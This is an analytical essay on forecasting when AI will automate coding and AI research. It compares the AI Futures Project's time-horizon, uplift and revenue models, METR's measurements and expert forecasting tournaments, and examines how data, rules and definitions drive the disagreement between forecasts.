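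Kwa's range for 1/v, based on educated guesses, is 1.5 to 4.2. With those values, going from 50% to 99% automation takes 1,000 to 240 million times as much effective compute. At the growth rate Kwa assumes for early 2026, about 13x a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years. The full model also assumes that automation speeds up research and that growth in computation and staff slows after 2029. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

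A five-year range is much narrower than the 21-year range that the time-horizon parameter produces. But nobody has tested whether v is easier to estimate, and Kwa doubted that a hindcast was feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. They did so because METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend, new models had continued that trend, and they had analysed the older data further. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

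Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A plain exponential gives a rough estimate of how much each change contributed. If the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours that April and a working year is 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes 12 doublings, so the shorter doubling time saves 18 months. Lowering the requirement to one year saves another six. About a quarter of the shift therefore came from his new judgement of what the milestone requires, and some of the rest came from METR's change of tasks.

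### Adding coding uplift and revenue

By August the group had become unhappy with relying on time horizons alone. Nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and people disagreed strongly about whether growth would be superexponential. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts based on revenue and on coding uplift, the speed-up engineers get from AI.

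Their simplest uplift model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Subtracting one removes the speed an engineer would have without AI. If uplift is u today, doubles (after subtracting one) every d months and has to reach U, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. The wait is then 5 × log₂ 19, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

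The doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Taken literally, that is a doubling about every two months. The group lengthened it to about 3.5 months because the later survey covered Claude Mythos, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to 5 months, out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The surveys are hard to compare because the 1.25x figure is a median among people chosen for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x figure is a geometric mean.

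The AI Futures Project fitted a curve linking a leading company's annualised revenue to its ECI score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, and the group estimated that the index was rising by 15 points a year. If both trends continued, revenue would grow tenfold each year, as Anthropic's had for several years. The group expected this growth to slow soon and used 5 to 7 times a year as its median current rate. A hundredfold rise takes 24 months at 10x a year, 28 at 7x and 34 at 5x, so the lower rate delays the forecast by 4 to 10 months. This has the same effect as damping, but the group chose the size of the slowdown without fitting it to past data.

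The overall forecast is a weighted mixture of the three methods, and each author chose their own weights. Uplift received the most weight, partly because it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what revenue or time horizon would correspond to one. The group also thought that uplift minus one came closer to growing exponentially with effective compute than the time horizon did, so the forecast depended less on how the curve bends. However, METR can measure time horizons, whereas estimates of uplift come mostly from asking people.

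The forecasters used the same model, but their forecasts for the Automated Coder were far apart. The last column shows a parameter for how quickly AI systems improve at choosing and interpreting experiments, which matters mainly after the Automated Coder is reached.

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Research-taste slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 |
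| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 2.69 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 2.3 |

These percentiles include adjustments that each author made outside the model. Lifland pushed his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes, because he had done the same with the *AI 2027* model and thought it had worked. Brendan Halstead found the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

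### When three methods agree

With Kokotajlo's parameters, time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates. Kokotajlo considered this a reason to be somewhat more confident in them, since he had guessed the parameters before anyone calculated the results.

The agreement of three methods on one date would be strong evidence if their errors were independent, but these methods share a model of computation and algorithmic progress. Each method sets the level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives, and the shared model determines when AI developers reach that level. If effective compute grew half as fast as the group expects, all three dates would be about twice as far away and would still agree.

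The parameters also came from one person, Kokotajlo, who had to imagine the revenue of a company with an Automated Coder because nobody has observed one. Someone who already expects the milestone around 2028 will probably find a revenue figure that companies reach in 2028 more plausible than one they reach in 2035. Guessing before seeing the results prevents deliberate tuning but doesn't remove this influence. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift parameters.

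Kokotajlo's three methods gave nearly the same date, but his overall median was 26 months earlier than Lifland's. Some of that gap comes from Lifland's adjustments outside the model, but changing the forecaster still seems to have moved the date more than changing the method did.

The agreement is somewhat informative, because if the methods had given 2028, 2035 and 2050, at least one of Kokotajlo's guesses would have been badly wrong. A better test would have different people set the parameters for each method without seeing one another's answers. The agreement made Kokotajlo only slightly more confident in his forecast. He moved the forecast one month earlier because of a different method, which compares events with the *AI 2027* scenario.

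### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI 2027 scenario contained many dated, numerical predictions, so we can estimate how fast AI is progressing relative to it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

Individual results varied a great deal. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, short of the predicted 85%. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had mistakenly published.

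The method of averaging also changed the result, even with the same predictions and outcomes. Averaging by category put progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In the scenario, AI takes over all coding around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 84% of the scenario's pace, that would take 25 months and happen in May 2027. At 58%, it would take 36 months and happen in April 2028, 11 months later.

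By August the group's estimate of the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. But applying one pace to the whole scenario assumes that every prediction is equally relevant to coding, and some concerned company valuations or public worry about AI, which coding capability doesn't depend on. The group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research lagged well behind its other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

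### November's surprise

METR's November assessment estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up about twofold, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this to a 1.7x speed-up from AI by taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. That put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although in August the group had judged most other measures to be behind it.

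The August model, which Lifland and colleagues had published less than three months earlier, had made this result look very unlikely. Even its most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's parameters, gave a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7x by November.

The forecasters switched to predicting when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, roughly meaning AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November, based on several extrapolations, the whole group thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development.

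| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much AI research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming AI can keep accelerating its own progress | Some time in 2027 |
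| Extending staff estimates of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

To get the February date, the group ran its August model many times with different parameters and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November. When it also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the date moved later, because the speed-up grew more slowly in the remaining runs.

Filtering treats the 1.7x estimate as a fact. Suppose instead that the prior probability of such a large speed-up was 4%, and that METR's staff would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it wasn't. Their report would then raise the probability to only 25%. The 4% might itself have been far too low, and the group had good reason to doubt the model after such an unexpected result. But then the filtered runs come from a model that may be wrong in other ways. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of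 the model's failure and reached no strong conclusion.

The 1.7x figure also depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up. If AI caused less than half of it, as Karthik Tadepalli argued, AI's contribution was below 1.4x, which would have been less surprising under the August model. Choosing a different curve can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about the data.

Several of the six methods in the table rely on information from Anthropic, so an unusual year at that company would affect all of those. Labour uplift gives the latest date even though it relies on staff reports, which the group thought might be too optimistic.

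Davidson agreed that the report was strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, because AI was already contributing more than expected and improving faster. But Davidson was unsure whether progress would then keep accelerating, and was less bullish than the AI Futures Project. METR had seen no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but wasn't confident about this.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also moved towards earlier dates but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz thought people who changed their minds sharply in November had mostly failed to update earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace of development.

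### Tournaments and expert panels

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a handful of people who mostly expect rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed much larger and more varied groups. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts). By the time of the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

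Both groups had underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

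The experts did better on all four, but these results aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all of them. Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general tendency to expect too little change can't explain both sets of errors.

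Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly outperform the rule, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The result supports extrapolation as a default for the next few years, but it doesn't show which trend to extend when two conflict.

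The institute found almost no correlation between the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts and how much risk they expected by 2100. It had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller study of why people disagree about the danger from AI. Its 22 participants, some concerned and others sceptical, spent weeks looking for questions whose answers could change their minds. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Among the questions due to be answered by 2030, one of the best would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

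The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants gave more weight to cases in which a more intelligent species displaced others. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar argument about which past transitions to use. A few more years of benchmark scores would do little to settle this kind of disagreement. Much of the dispute was about speed, because the two groups' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years.

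More recently, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported on a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. Disagreement between experts made up about half the total variation in their forecasts, and the rest was uncertainty within each person's own forecast.

The time-horizon forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) show that panellists were relying on METR's original long-run trend, a doubling every seven months. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when it began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies the same seven-month doubling time. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have given 7.6 hours.

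METR measured Claude Mythos's time horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. The long-run trend had again given the less accurate forecast, as it had with Ajeya Cotra's January forecast. However, one measurement of a new model could also reflect a jump.

The experts expected growth to slow sharply after 2026. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so on the experts' date each doubling would take about two and a half years or more. The experts' medians come from separate questions, so no single person necessarily holds both views. But together they look like a long-run trend with very heavy damping, and METR's series had not yet shown such a slowdown.

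### Separating rules from data and definitions

Forecasters who name different dates may still agree about rules. The simple uplift model makes this easy to examine because its inputs can be changed one at a time. The table starts from Kokotajlo's August estimates.

| Change | Source of disagreement | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04x | Data | Spring 2030 |
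| Uplift today is 4x | Data | September 2027 |
| Each doubling is 10% shorter than the last | Rule | February 2028 |
| The milestone requires 32x | Definition | September 2028 |

The two estimates of today's uplift are 4x, from Anthropic's April survey, and 1.04x, the low end of a METR study. METR thought its result was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The choice of estimate moves the milestone's forecast date by about two and a half years, while changing the curve's shape moves it by only three months because the milestone is just over four doublings away.

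METR can measure time horizons fairly consistently, but the milestone is so many doublings away that a small change in the curve's shape changes the forecast a lot. When the AI Futures Project moved most of its weight from time horizons to uplift, its forecast became less sensitive to the choice of rule but more sensitive to poor data.

The same approach helps explain the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. In April their doubling times for the time horizon differed by half a month. Over the ten or so doublings needed to reach a one-year horizon, that difference adds up to about five months, but their median forecasts were two years apart. Most of their disagreement must therefore have come from something other than the current growth rate, such as the horizon an Automated Coder needs, how the curve bends, or how much to allow for mistakes in the model.

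Differences in definition can have far larger effects on forecasts. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The researchers also gave very different answers when asked for the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year than when asked for the year matching a given probability. Neither difference could have come from different readings of the trend, since the survey covered one population of researchers at one time.

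The expert panel and the AI Futures Project appear to be more than 20 years apart. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence is 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028. The panel's definition requires less ability, since AI only has to outperform the 90th percentile of professionals on 90% of their non-physical tasks. But the AI must also be a commercial product that costs at most five times as much as human labour, and a majority of the panel must agree that it exists.

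The questions also differ in that the AI Futures Project assumes nobody deliberately slows development, while the panel's forecast includes that possibility. The panel also answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Cost, regulation and newer evidence could account for several years of the gap, but probably not for two decades. Much of the rest seems to come from the choice of rule, because the panel's experts expected progress to slow soon in their time-horizon forecasts, while the AI Futures Project expected it to speed up.
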